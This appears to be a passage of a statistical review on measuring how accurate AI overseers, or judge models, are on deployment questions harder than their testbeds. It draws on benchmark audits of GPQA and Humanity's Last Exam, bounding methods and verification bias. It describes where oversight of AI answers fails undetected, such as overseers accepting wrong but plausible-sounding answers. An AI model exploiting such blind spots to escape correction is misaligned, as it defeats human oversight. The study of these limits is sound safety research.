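If models give different answers to a question, at most one answer is right, so disagreement is evidence of difficulty that requires no answer key. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the wording was under the second model. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, this signal's chance of ranking a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing.

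Agreement is much weaker evidence that a question is easy. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical question from the same system. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a standard set of medical examination questions, and 79.0% of the time on a set of expert-level questions. An easy stratum defined by unanimity would therefore contain mostly correct answers on MedQA but mostly wrong ones on the expert-level set. Showing the system evidence against its unanimous answer helped somewhat. It abandoned wrong answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5% of the time.

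Using different models doesn't make the errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a physics problem on which all four models answered 2,500 revolutions when the reference answer was 3,536, because they all modelled the acceleration the same way. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models agreed more often when both were wrong.

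Statistical models can extract more from patterns of agreement, but they need assumptions that are doubtful here. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each of nine small models is without reference answers. It assumes that the models err independently and that each model is equally reliable on every question. The estimates give useful weights for combining the models' answers, but the second assumption rules out differences in difficulty between questions. The paper also leaves out of the estimation any question on which all the models agree, because such questions don't show which model is more reliable.

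### Hard to answer, hard to check, hard for this overseer

"Hard" can mean three things. A question is hard to answer if people or models seldom get it right. An answer is hard to check if judging whether it is correct takes a lot of skill or work. An answer is hard for a particular overseer if that overseer often misjudges it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them. By contrast, a model can quickly generate the claim that no two clauses of a long contract conflict, but a lawyer may need days to confirm it.

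Even the difficulty of answering a question depends on who is answering. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of AI models to estimate Rasch difficulties for questions in six datasets, then compared them with measures such as school grade, length and expert ratings. Most correlations were weak, and some changed sign between datasets. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but at −0.08 on the harder competition problems in MATH.

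Examinations show the same gap between people and models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 70.4% of the medical licensing questions in the hardest third for students were each solved by more than 90% of the AI models tested. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed. Expert difficulty labels were little better at predicting AI errors on questions about the EU's AI Act. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), eight AI systems failed 13.0% of the marking criteria on questions labelled easy and 12.6% on those labelled hard.

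For checking, the most direct comparison comes from Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They had 17 small AI judges rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article, as eight people had already done. They fitted an extended Rasch model to each group's ratings, which predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being rated. They counted a case as hard to judge if the actual ratings were far from the predictions.

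People and AI judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which cases were hard to judge (0.09). Using only expert raters and the larger AI judges raised the first correlation to 0.69 but left the second at 0.09. The AI judges found consistency with the article hard to judge in 75% of cases, and people did in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. The study measures how unpredictable the ratings are, not whether they are mistaken, so a case on which all the judges made the same error could count as easy. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that strata based on human difficulty would group together the cases an AI overseer gets wrong.

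*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) similarly found that, for short answers written by children, how well human markers agreed with each other on a question did not reliably predict how well AI markers agreed with them.

Asking an AI overseer how hard it finds a question may not help much either. Li and colleagues checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they got wrong. The average score was 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, even though the models saw the correct answer when they rated each question. The study looked at mistakes in answering questions rather than in judging answers, but a deployed overseer would not have the correct answer when rating difficulty.

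The internal consistency of an overseer's verdicts also cannot replace reference answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) computed a standard reliability coefficient of 0.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on checklists. Error-free verdicts on the same answers also gave 0.52. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

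The ideal difficulty label for reweighting would be the probability that the overseer misjudges a given answer, but nobody can measure that at deployment. Researchers can test a substitute on the testbed by assigning labels without looking at the reference answers, then checking whether the overseer's accuracy falls as labelled difficulty rises. A label that passes this test may still fail on harder questions, as unanimity did on the expert-level medical set.

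### How noisy labels weaken the correction

Suppose a testbed has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, while 80% of deployment questions are hard. Suppose also that the labels are wrong at random for one question in five.

| | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, noisy labels | Deployment share, correct labels | Deployment share, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 84% | 20% | 32% |
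| Hard | 60% | 66% | 80% | 68% |

The overseer's unweighted testbed accuracy is 75%. Reweighting with correct labels gives the true deployment accuracy, 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 60 = 66%. With noisy labels, it gives 0.32 × 84 + 0.68 × 66 = 71.8%, a drop of 3.2 points instead of 9. The drop is too small because noisy labels put some questions in the wrong stratum, which brings the two strata's accuracies closer together, and their deployment shares too.

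The noise also breaks the equal-accuracy condition. Of the questions labelled easy, a fifth are actually hard in the testbed, compared with half at deployment. The overseer's accuracy on questions labelled easy is therefore 84% in the testbed and 75% at deployment. Collecting more questions wouldn't help, because this error doesn't come from sampling.

Errors in one direction can be worse than random ones. Suppose researchers use correct labels to measure accuracy on easy and hard questions, but label the deployment questions with a rater that calls 83% of hard questions easy, as GPT-4o did on the programming problems. Even if the rater labels every easy question correctly, 86% of deployment questions will appear easy. The reweighted accuracy will then be about 86%, which is 20 points too high and further from the truth than the unweighted figure. Researchers could correct the shares if they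 knew how often the rater mislabels each kind of deployment question, but they can measure those error rates only on questions whose difficulty they already know.

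## Statistical theory when deployment questions are harder than any tested

Reweighting can only change how much each testbed verdict counts. When deployment questions are harder than any in the testbed, there are no verdicts at that difficulty to reweight, so the overlap assumption fails and no choice of weights can fix it.

Some gaps in a testbed are accidental. Researchers who split 200 items by difficulty and subject may find no hard chemistry questions, and can then write a few. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, distinguish such gaps from structural ones, where the way the data arose rules out a kind of case. Questions that nobody can answer are a structural gap, so a testbed ten times the size would still contain none.

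A regression can hide the lack of test data on harder questions, because it returns a prediction for any difficulty. The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this problem, because it computes its correction only from errors on tested questions.

The earlier three-stratum example had a deployment mix of 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard questions. Suppose half of those hard questions are harder than any question tested.

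| Stratum | Testbed items | Deployment share | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10% | 92% |
| Medium | 70 | 30% | 78% |
| Hard | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Untested | 0 | 30% | unknown |

The tested strata contribute 0.10 × 92 + 0.30 × 78 + 0.30 × 60 = 50.6 points to the overall accuracy. The untested stratum contributes 0.30 times the overseer's accuracy on that stratum, which the testbed doesn't measure.

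### Restricting the claim or dropping difficulty

Researchers can limit the claim to the 70% of deployment questions that the testbed covers. Accuracy on those questions is 50.6 / 0.70 = 72.3%, and this estimate requires no assumptions beyond those of ordinary reweighting. But it no longer answers the original question, and Zivich and colleagues point out that people still have to decide what to do about the excluded cases. People also have to recognise those cases. A difficulty rater that never uses the top of its scale would label the untested questions "hard", and the estimate would return to 68.6% with no sign that anything was missing.

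Another option is to drop difficulty from the analysis, which amounts to assuming that the overseer is equally accurate at every level. The testbed average of 82.3% would then apply to deployment. That figure is impossible in this example, because even an overseer who made no mistakes on the untested questions would reach only 50.6 + 30 = 80.6% overall.

### Bounding the answer

Accuracy in the untested stratum could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so overall accuracy lies between 50.6% and 80.6%. The width of this range equals the untested share, so adding testbed items of the existing kinds doesn't narrow it. Those items reduce only the sampling error at each end, which widens the range to roughly 45% to 87% with 200 items.

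*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The paper estimates how often an agent succeeds from an AI judge's verdicts on its runs. If the judge's error rates can't be estimated from labelled runs for some share of the runs, the success rate can only be narrowed to a range as wide as that share. In the paper's worked example, the share is 20%, the range is 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate is 52.5%. Bounds this wide can't give a precise estimate, but they can still rule out a bad extrapolation, such as the 43.1% obtained by applying the judge's error rates on short runs to long ones.

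The uncovered share grows quickly as researchers describe cases in more detail. Ameur and colleagues sorted simulated runs into 48 cells by length, type of task and use of tools, and counted a cell as covered if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. The covered cells held only 21% of the runs of interest with 600 labelled runs, and 80% with 4,800.

Narrower bounds require assumptions about the untested stratum:

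| Assumption about the untested stratum | Accuracy there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 50.6–80.6% |
| No better than on hard questions | 0–60% | 50.6–68.6% |
| Also at most 25 points worse than on hard questions | 35–60% | 61.1–68.6% |
| No better than on hard questions, no worse than a coin | 50–60% | 65.6–68.6% |

The 25-point limit is a smoothness assumption, meaning that accuracy can't change too much between neighbouring difficulty levels. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) derives bounds from similar assumptions for a related problem, predicting how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one. Measured accuracy falls by 14 points from easy to medium and by 18 from medium to hard, but the next drop could exceed 25 because error rates can change sharply. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded agents'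 work on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, and only 18% to 48% among the longest.

The range in the last row of the table is narrow enough to almost settle the question, but nearly all of that narrowness comes from assuming that the overseer is at least as accurate as a coin toss. This is hard to defend, because an overseer who can't follow an answer probably judges it by how it sounds. Suppose the model gets 10% of the untested questions right, and the overseer accepts 90% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts still carry a little information, but its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 31.5%. It would be even less accurate if wrong answers sounded better than right ones. On the expert-level medical questions where unanimous answers were wrong 79% of the time, an overseer who accepted unanimous answers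 would have been right about only 21% of them.

The upper limit of 60% can fail too. A strict overseer might reject nearly everything it can't follow, say 80% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong ones. With the same base rate of 10%, its accuracy would be 87.5%, far above its accuracy on hard questions. The overseer would still be little use to anyone who needs answers, since only 31% of the few it accepts would be correct.

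### Extrapolating a curve

The most tempting way to get a single figure is to continue the trend. Code the four strata as difficulties 1 to 4 and fit two curves to the three measured accuracies. One is a plain logistic curve, which can fall all the way to zero:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(3.41 − 1.02 × difficulty)).

The other is a logistic curve that levels off at 50%, as it would if an overseer who was out of its depth simply guessed:

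accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^−(3.22 − 1.52 × difficulty)).

| Difficulty | Measured | Plain logistic | Logistic with a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 92% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| 2 (medium) | 78% | 79.8% | 77.1% |
| 3 (hard) | 60% | 58.7% | 60.3% |
| 4 (untested) | unknown | 34% | 53% |
| Overall, deployment mix | | 60.8% | 66.4% |

Both curves pass within two points of every measurement, but in the untested stratum they are 19 points apart. The curve with the floor fits slightly better, but this is very weak evidence for it because the figure for hard questions comes from 30 items and has a standard error of 9 points. Within the tested range, the curves differ most at medium difficulty, by 2.7 points, and it would take roughly 900 medium items to make that gap twice the standard error.

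Even a perfect fit on the tested questions wouldn't establish how accurate the overseer is on harder ones. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a line that is known exactly where data exist and then continues in several different ways beyond them, none of which the data can rule out. An overseer's accuracy could follow the plain logistic curve precisely up to difficulty 3 and then drop sharply, perhaps because the overseer can no longer follow the reasoning.

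Confidence intervals don't account for the risk of choosing the wrong curve shape. For the plain logistic curve, the 95% interval in the untested stratum runs from about 15% to 61%, which includes the other curve's 53%. With ten times as many items and the same measured accuracies, the interval would run from 27% to 42% and exclude 53%, but the estimate would still depend on the shape the researchers chose.

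Numbering the difficulty levels 1 to 4 also assumes that the untested questions are as far beyond the hard ones as the hard ones are beyond the medium. If the untested questions should be coded 5 instead, the plain curve predicts 16% and the curve with the floor predicts 51%. Item response theory can put scored questions on a common scale, but it can't measure where an unscored question falls on it.

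### Adding outside knowledge

Zivich and colleagues propose synthesis estimators, which use a statistical model where there are data and a separate model, built from other evidence, where there are none. In their example, a trial had compared two HIV drugs with one, and they wanted to estimate the average effect on CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, after 20 weeks among American women with HIV. The women in the trial started with CD4 counts between 124 and 771, while counts in the cohort representing the target population ranged from 0 to 1,972.

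They began by splitting the cohort into women within the trial's range (71%), below it (20%) and above it (9%). For the women within the range, they reweighted the trial data to match the cohort and estimated a gain of 78 cells per cubic millimetre. For the others, they used earlier drug studies, which suggested that two drugs would hardly do worse than one, so they set the lowest plausible effect at −20. They set the highest at 150 for women with low counts and 100 for women with high counts.

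They then calculated the lowest and highest possible averages. The covered women contribute about 0.71 × 78 = 55. Adding the lowest values for the women outside that group gives 50, and adding the highest gives 94. With sampling error, the range is 23 to 120, so the second drug appears to help. Plain extrapolation from the trial gave 51 with an interval from −47 to 150, which doesn't rule out harm from the second drug.

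If the outside evidence is good enough to judge which values are more plausible, the researchers can replace the range with a distribution. They draw the outside values from that distribution and the statistical model's parameters from the parameters' own distribution, resample the target population, and compute the effect. They repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results.

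In this framework, extrapolation is a synthesis estimator whose outside model assumes with complete certainty that the fitted curve continues unchanged. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about dropping a variable, and about restricting the population and then applying the result to everyone. Each assumes a correction of exactly zero. The worst-case bounds are also a special case, in which the outside model predicts all failures or all successes.

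Simulations by Zivich and colleagues show how much depends on the outside model. They simulated an HIV trial that admitted only patients with CD4 counts up to 300, and a target population without that limit. The trial data followed a straight line in both scenarios, but beyond 300 the line continued in one and bent in the other.

| Method | Coverage, line continues | Coverage, line bends |
|---|---|---|
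| Restrict the population | 0% | 0% |
| Drop the CD4 count | 0% | 2% |
| Extrapolate | 95% | 7% |
| Synthesis, accurate outside knowledge | 94% | 95% |
| Synthesis, wide range centred on no bend | 100% | 95% |

Coverage here is how often a 95% interval contained the true effect in the whole target population. When the line bent, extrapolation overestimated the effect by 22% on average, and its intervals were about as narrow as when the line stayed straight. The synthesis that allowed a wide range of bends, centred on no bend, was off by almost the same amount, but its intervals were two and a half times as wide and usually contained the true effect.

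The accurate outside knowledge came from a further simulated sample of 2,000 people drawn from the target population, including people with counts above 300. Researchers can't get such a sample for questions that nobody can answer. Wrong outside knowledge can also be worse than none. *Transportability without positivity* simulated a trial that contained only men, while two thirds of the target population were women. Ignoring the difference gave 4% coverage, and accurate knowledge of it raised coverage to between 95% and 98%. Knowledge that had the direction of the difference backwards gave 0% coverage and about twice as much bias as ignoring it.

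For an overseer, the outside model would have to supply how often answers to the untested questions are correct (the base rate), how often the overseer accepts a correct answer (sensitivity), and how often it rejects a wrong one (specificity). Suppose a panel of experts puts the base rate between 10% and 30%, sensitivity between 0.7 and 0.9, and specificity between 0.2 and 0.4. The overseer's accuracy on the untested questions then lies between 25% and 55%, and its overall accuracy between 58.1% and 67.1%.

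This is less than a third as wide as the bounds without assumptions, but it is only as reliable as the panel's ranges. The HIV researchers could draw on studies of how the drugs behave in the body and of patients with low counts. We have no comparable knowledge of why overseers fail or how quickly their accuracy falls as questions get harder, and only tests of real forecasts can show whether anyone's ranges deserve trust. Comparing two overseers may require less outside information. One of the two synthesis estimators needs it only for the difference between treatments, so a comparison of overseers with and without an AI assistant would need a range only for how much the assistant helps.

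### What the acceptance rate adds

One fact about the untested stratum is available without reference answers: how often the overseer accepts. It obeys the equation

share accepted = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate).

The Rogan-Gladen correction is this equation solved for the base rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the equation to failures instead of correct answers to set a pass mark for an AI model. Suppose a judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of correct answers, and the model may fail at most 5% of the time. The judge should flag at most 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 13.5% of the answers. The 80% and 10% rates come from answers with known labels, which the untested stratum doesn't have.

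Suppose the overseer accepts 70% of the answers there, about the same as the 72% it accepts in the hard stratum. Many different situations would produce that figure:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% | 78% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 33% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 9% | 37% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | anything | 30–70% | same as base rate |
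| 0.60 | 0.90 | impossible | | |

The last row is an example of what the equation can exclude, since an overseer with those error rates accepts at most 60% of answers, even if all of them are correct. But the equation can't distinguish an excellent overseer of a good model from a poor overseer of a bad one. By itself it doesn't narrow the bounds at all, because an overseer that accepts 70% of answers could be right every time (if 70% are correct) or wrong every time (if 30% are correct).

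Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that every base rate from 0% to 100% fits any pattern of verdicts, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. This holds even if correct answers are assumed to be at least as likely to be accepted as wrong ones, since that assumption allows the two to be equally likely. They also prove that, without stronger assumptions, a method whose 95% intervals actually contain the base rate 95% of the time must return the whole range from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of cases.

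Several judges can do better, but only if their errors are independent. Ameur and colleagues show that the pattern of agreement among three such judges determines the base rate and each judge's error rates without any labels. In a simulated example where the judges shared a source of error, this method gave an estimate of 50.2% when the true value was 52.5%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. Users of the method have to choose how much dependence to allow for on other grounds, because it can't be determined from the three judges' verdicts.

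The acceptance rate is more useful when combined with other knowledge. If the model gets at most 20% of the untested questions right and the overseer accepts 70% of its answers, then at least 50 of every 100 answers are wrong but accepted, so the overseer's accuracy on these questions is at most 50%, whatever its error rates. The acceptance rate also helps narrow the expert panel's ranges. With low sensitivity, low specificity and a base rate of 10%, for example, the overseer would accept 79% of the answers, not 70%. Removing the combinations that are inconsistent with the 70% acceptance rate reduces the range for accuracy in the untested stratum from 25–55% to 34–54%, and the range for overall accuracy from 58.1–67.1% to 60.8–66.8%.

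### Assuming only limits on judge error

Researchers may be willing to say that an overseer is never worse than some minimum without claiming to know its error rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer work out what follows from that:

(share accepted + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ base rate ≤ share accepted / minimum sensitivity,

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit holds because the overseer accepts at least the minimum fraction of the correct answers, so there can't be too many of them. The lower limit applies the same argument to rejected answers. These are the narrowest limits that a single yes-or-no verdict allows, and they permit the errors of several judges to depend on each other in any way.

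They tested the limits on 1,000 texts, of which experts had labelled 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Its sensitivity was 0.795 and its specificity 0.871, which puts the share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in those two figures widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding two weaker models did not narrow the range, because GPT-4's limits were already tighter than theirs at both ends. The test was close to a best case because the error rates were measured on the same texts.

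In the untested stratum, with 70% of answers accepted, the result depends heavily on the minimums:

| Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Base rate | Accuracy, untested stratum | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 40–87.5% | 70–100% | 71.6–80.6% |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0–100% | 30–100% | 59.6–80.6% |

The upper row assumes a specificity of at least 0.5, but the overseer's specificity on hard questions was only 0.4. The row's reassuring result therefore depends on the overseer catching errors better on questions beyond the testbed than on the hardest ones in it. The lower row makes a more defensible assumption and leaves the base rate completely unconstrained.

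With a single yes-or-no verdict, minimums like these cannot conflict with the observed acceptance rate, because a flawless overseer would satisfy them at any acceptance rate. Graded scores or several judges can produce a conflict. If no base rate fits the observed scores, then, sampling error aside, at least one of the assumed minimums is wrong. This is one of the few ways unlabelled answers can show that an assumption about the overseer has failed, but a lack of conflict doesn't confirm the assumption.

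*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on judge error to estimate a model's failure rate as a single number instead of a range. The method takes a small set of human-labelled answers, a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts, and a plausible interval for each of the judge's error rates. It looks for the failure rate and error rates that make both sets of data most probable, considering only error rates inside the intervals. With 50 human labels and 10,000 verdicts on whether a small model had classified online comments correctly, it was more precise than every practical alternative tested in the paper.

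They also took the intervals from a different dataset, of hateful and offensive posts, and the method still did best. This was an easy test of transport because the judge was about equally accurate on both datasets. It caught 94.8% of errors on one and 93.9% on the other, and wrongly flagged 6.3% and 5.3% of correct classifications. In simulations where the intervals were further off, narrow intervals could make the estimate no better than a form of prediction-powered inference that uses no such intervals, or even worse. Wider intervals made the estimate more robust but less precise.

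The 50 human labels must come from the same kind of answers as the 10,000 verdicts. The untested stratum has no labels, so the calculation can use only the share of answers accepted there. Every combination of error rates and base rate that satisfies the acceptance-rate equation then fits equally well. Shen and colleagues' intervals would still rule out some combinations, but the best anyone could report is a range like those in the table.

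## How testbeds are built and which questions they leave out

Researchers can add a hard question to a testbed only if they can find a reference answer for it, so adding hard questions doesn't make the testbed representative of hard questions in general. The construction of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), two well-known benchmarks of very difficult academic questions, shows what this requirement leaves out. Both were designed to test models, but researchers can also use their reference answers to score an overseer who judges the models' answers.

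### How questions get in

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and then other experts in the same field and skilled non-experts tried to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the experts' accuracy as 65%, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-experts reached only 34%, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

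Most researchers now use a subset called GPQA Diamond. It keeps the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, and drops the other 56%. Some of the dropped questions were too easy for non-experts. The experts failed to agree on others, and these most resemble questions without a reference answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) relies more on models to select its questions. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a worked solution, and several models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1, then tried it. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, in case that model had guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about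 13,000 questions got past the models to human reviewers. Fewer than one in five of those reached the public set, though the organisers also kept some questions for a private set.

The reviewers had graduate degrees and followed written rules. Every question needed an objectively correct answer that was already known or could be worked out. Requests for a proof, an explanation or a new theory scored zero, as did questions about ethics. The reviewers did not have to confirm the contributor's answer if that would take more than five minutes.

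### Wrong reference answers

Filtering out questions that models can solve raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the models can solve 85% of the rest. The filter removes about 808 of the 950 sound questions. It removes almost none of the other 50, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the contributor's and is marked wrong. The share of wrong reference answers rises from 5% to 26%, and the reviewers have only a few minutes per question to find them.

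Auditors have found many errors in HLE, though their figures vary with what they count as an error. Phan and colleagues had experts check two samples of 200 questions, and revised the set after the first. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set's answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, put the share of wrong or misleading answers in biology and chemistry at about 29%, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Part of the gap comes from procedure, since Phan and colleagues' 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence that confirmed the answer, such as a decades-old paper, which the others had missed.

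In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, so these counts don't show that most of the reference answers were wrong. But where the researchers corrected the question or the answer, models scored 30 to 40 points higher than before.

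The latest audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), examined the 98 of 202 HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to mistakes by the model. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI of its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, then revised 135 and removed 12.

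GPQA Diamond appears to contain fewer errors, probably because its makers paid for expert agreement. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions for research on oversight, includes its questions with new expert reviews. The reviewers disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions, and the researchers marked those seven as unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in models' answers instead, and flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA questions it analysed. On these questions, the weaker models answered almost at random while the stronger ones converged on the same option, which was marked wrong. The reference answer could be wrong, but a well-designed wrong option can produce the same pattern. The paper treats GPQA's answers as correct because non-experts can't reliably judge them.

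Even seven doubtful questions are a problem when models make few mistakes. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page gives a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, which leaves about nine wrong answers out of 198. Measuring an overseer's specificity on that model's answers would use only those nine, and some of the answers marked wrong might be correct.

Wrong reference answers usually make an overseer look worse. Suppose 15 of 100 reference answers are wrong, the model answers all 15 of those questions correctly, and the overseer's verdicts are right 80% of the time on both groups of questions. On the 85 questions with correct reference answers, 68 verdicts are scored as right. On the other 15, the overseer correctly accepts 12 answers, which are scored as errors, and wrongly rejects 3, which are scored as right. Its measured accuracy is therefore 71%.

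Measured accuracy can also be too high. If the overseer shares the question writers' misconceptions, it rejects all 15 true answers and gets credit for every rejection. Its measured accuracy is then 83%, while its real accuracy is 68%. This could easily happen with non-experts who learned the subject from the same outdated textbook as the question writers.

### Selection on answerability

Even if every reference answer were correct, testbeds would still have a selection problem. A question gets a reference answer partly because someone can check the answer, for example by substituting it into an equation or comparing it with a published measurement. The features that make an answer checkable also help the overseer, so overseers are likely to do better on testbed questions than on equally hard questions that were left out.

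Suppose there are 200 hard questions, and models are equally likely to answer each one correctly. Only half of the questions have answers that can be readily checked.

| Hard questions | Overseer's accuracy | Experts settle | Experts can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 checkable | 70% | 90 | 10 |
| 100 not readily checkable | 40% | 30 | 70 |
| All 200 | 55% | 120 | 80 |

Researchers can score the overseer only on the 120 settled questions, where its accuracy is (90 × 70 + 30 × 40) / 120 = 62.5%. Its accuracy on the 80 unsettled questions is (10 × 70 + 70 × 40) / 80 = 43.8%. Reweighting by difficulty can't correct the gap, because every question has the same difficulty label. The prediction for the unsettled questions will still be 62.5%, almost 19 points too high.

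The size of the gap follows from a short formula:

accuracy on settled questions − accuracy on unsettled questions = covariance / (share settled × share unsettled).

The covariance measures how much the chance of settling a question and the overseer's accuracy on it rise and fall together. In the example, the chance of settling averages 0.6 and accuracy averages 0.55. Each question is either above both averages or below both, by 0.3 for the chance of settling and 0.15 for accuracy. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, and dividing it by 0.6 × 0.4 gives 0.1875. If checkability helped the experts but not the overseer, the covariance would be zero and the testbed figure would carry over.

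Nobody knows how large the gap is for real overseers, since measuring it would require reference answers to the unsettled questions. The audits show that some fields lose far more questions than others. Among the HLE questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, the auditors judged over 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine to be valid. In physics they could validate only 30%, and in engineering and the humanities even fewer. They couldn't tell whether most of the rest were valid. They attempted repairs only in five scientific fields where they could reliably determine the correct answer. Auditing a testbed therefore removes errors, but also disproportionately removes questions that are hard to check.

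Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79% to 95% on their six corrected physics benchmarks, but that GPT-based agents fully solved none of several open problems in theoretical physics. These results concern answering questions rather than judging answers, and the open problems may have been harder. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat closed-ended questions as representative of physics as a whole.

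### Verification bias

Medicine has a similar problem, known as verification bias. To check a test result, doctors need a definitive procedure such as a biopsy, which they seldom perform on patients who seem healthy. In 1983 the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes showed how this distorts a test's measured accuracy and how to correct the distortion under certain conditions.

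If 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease, take a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, 220 test positive and 780 test negative. The disease is present in 140 of the positives and 60 of the negatives. If doctors verify every positive result but only a random tenth of the negative ones, they find 140 cases among the positives and 6 among the 78 verified negatives. Among the verified patients, sensitivity appears to be 140 / 146, or 96%, and specificity 72 / 152, or 47%.

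The correction scales up the verified negatives. If 6 of 78 had the disease, then about 60 of all 780 did, which brings sensitivity back to 140 / 200, or 70%. The method is a form of poststratification by test result. It requires that, among patients with the same test result, those whom doctors verify are as likely to have the disease as the others.

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues is an example of this selective checking, because the physicists examined only questions that the model had failed. Removing the 86 flawed questions left 116, 104 of which had not been audited. Any flawed questions among those 104 where the model happened to match the reference answer would still count in its favour. The rise in its score from 47% to 79% may therefore be somewhat too large, and auditing a random sample of the 104 would show by how much.

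The same logic applies to the 200 hard questions, although there the kind of question, rather than the overseer's verdict, determines which answers can be verified. Statisticians say that answers are missing at random if recorded features fully explain which ones are missing, so that among questions with the same features, the overseer does equally well on those with and without answers. If this condition holds and researchers record whether each question is checkable, they can reweight the measured accuracy to match the mix of unsettled questions. Of the unsettled questions, 12.5% are checkable and 87.5% are not. Weighting the overseer's 70% accuracy on checkable questions and 40% accuracy on the others by these shares gives 0.125 × 70 + 0.875 × 40, which is the correct 43.8%.

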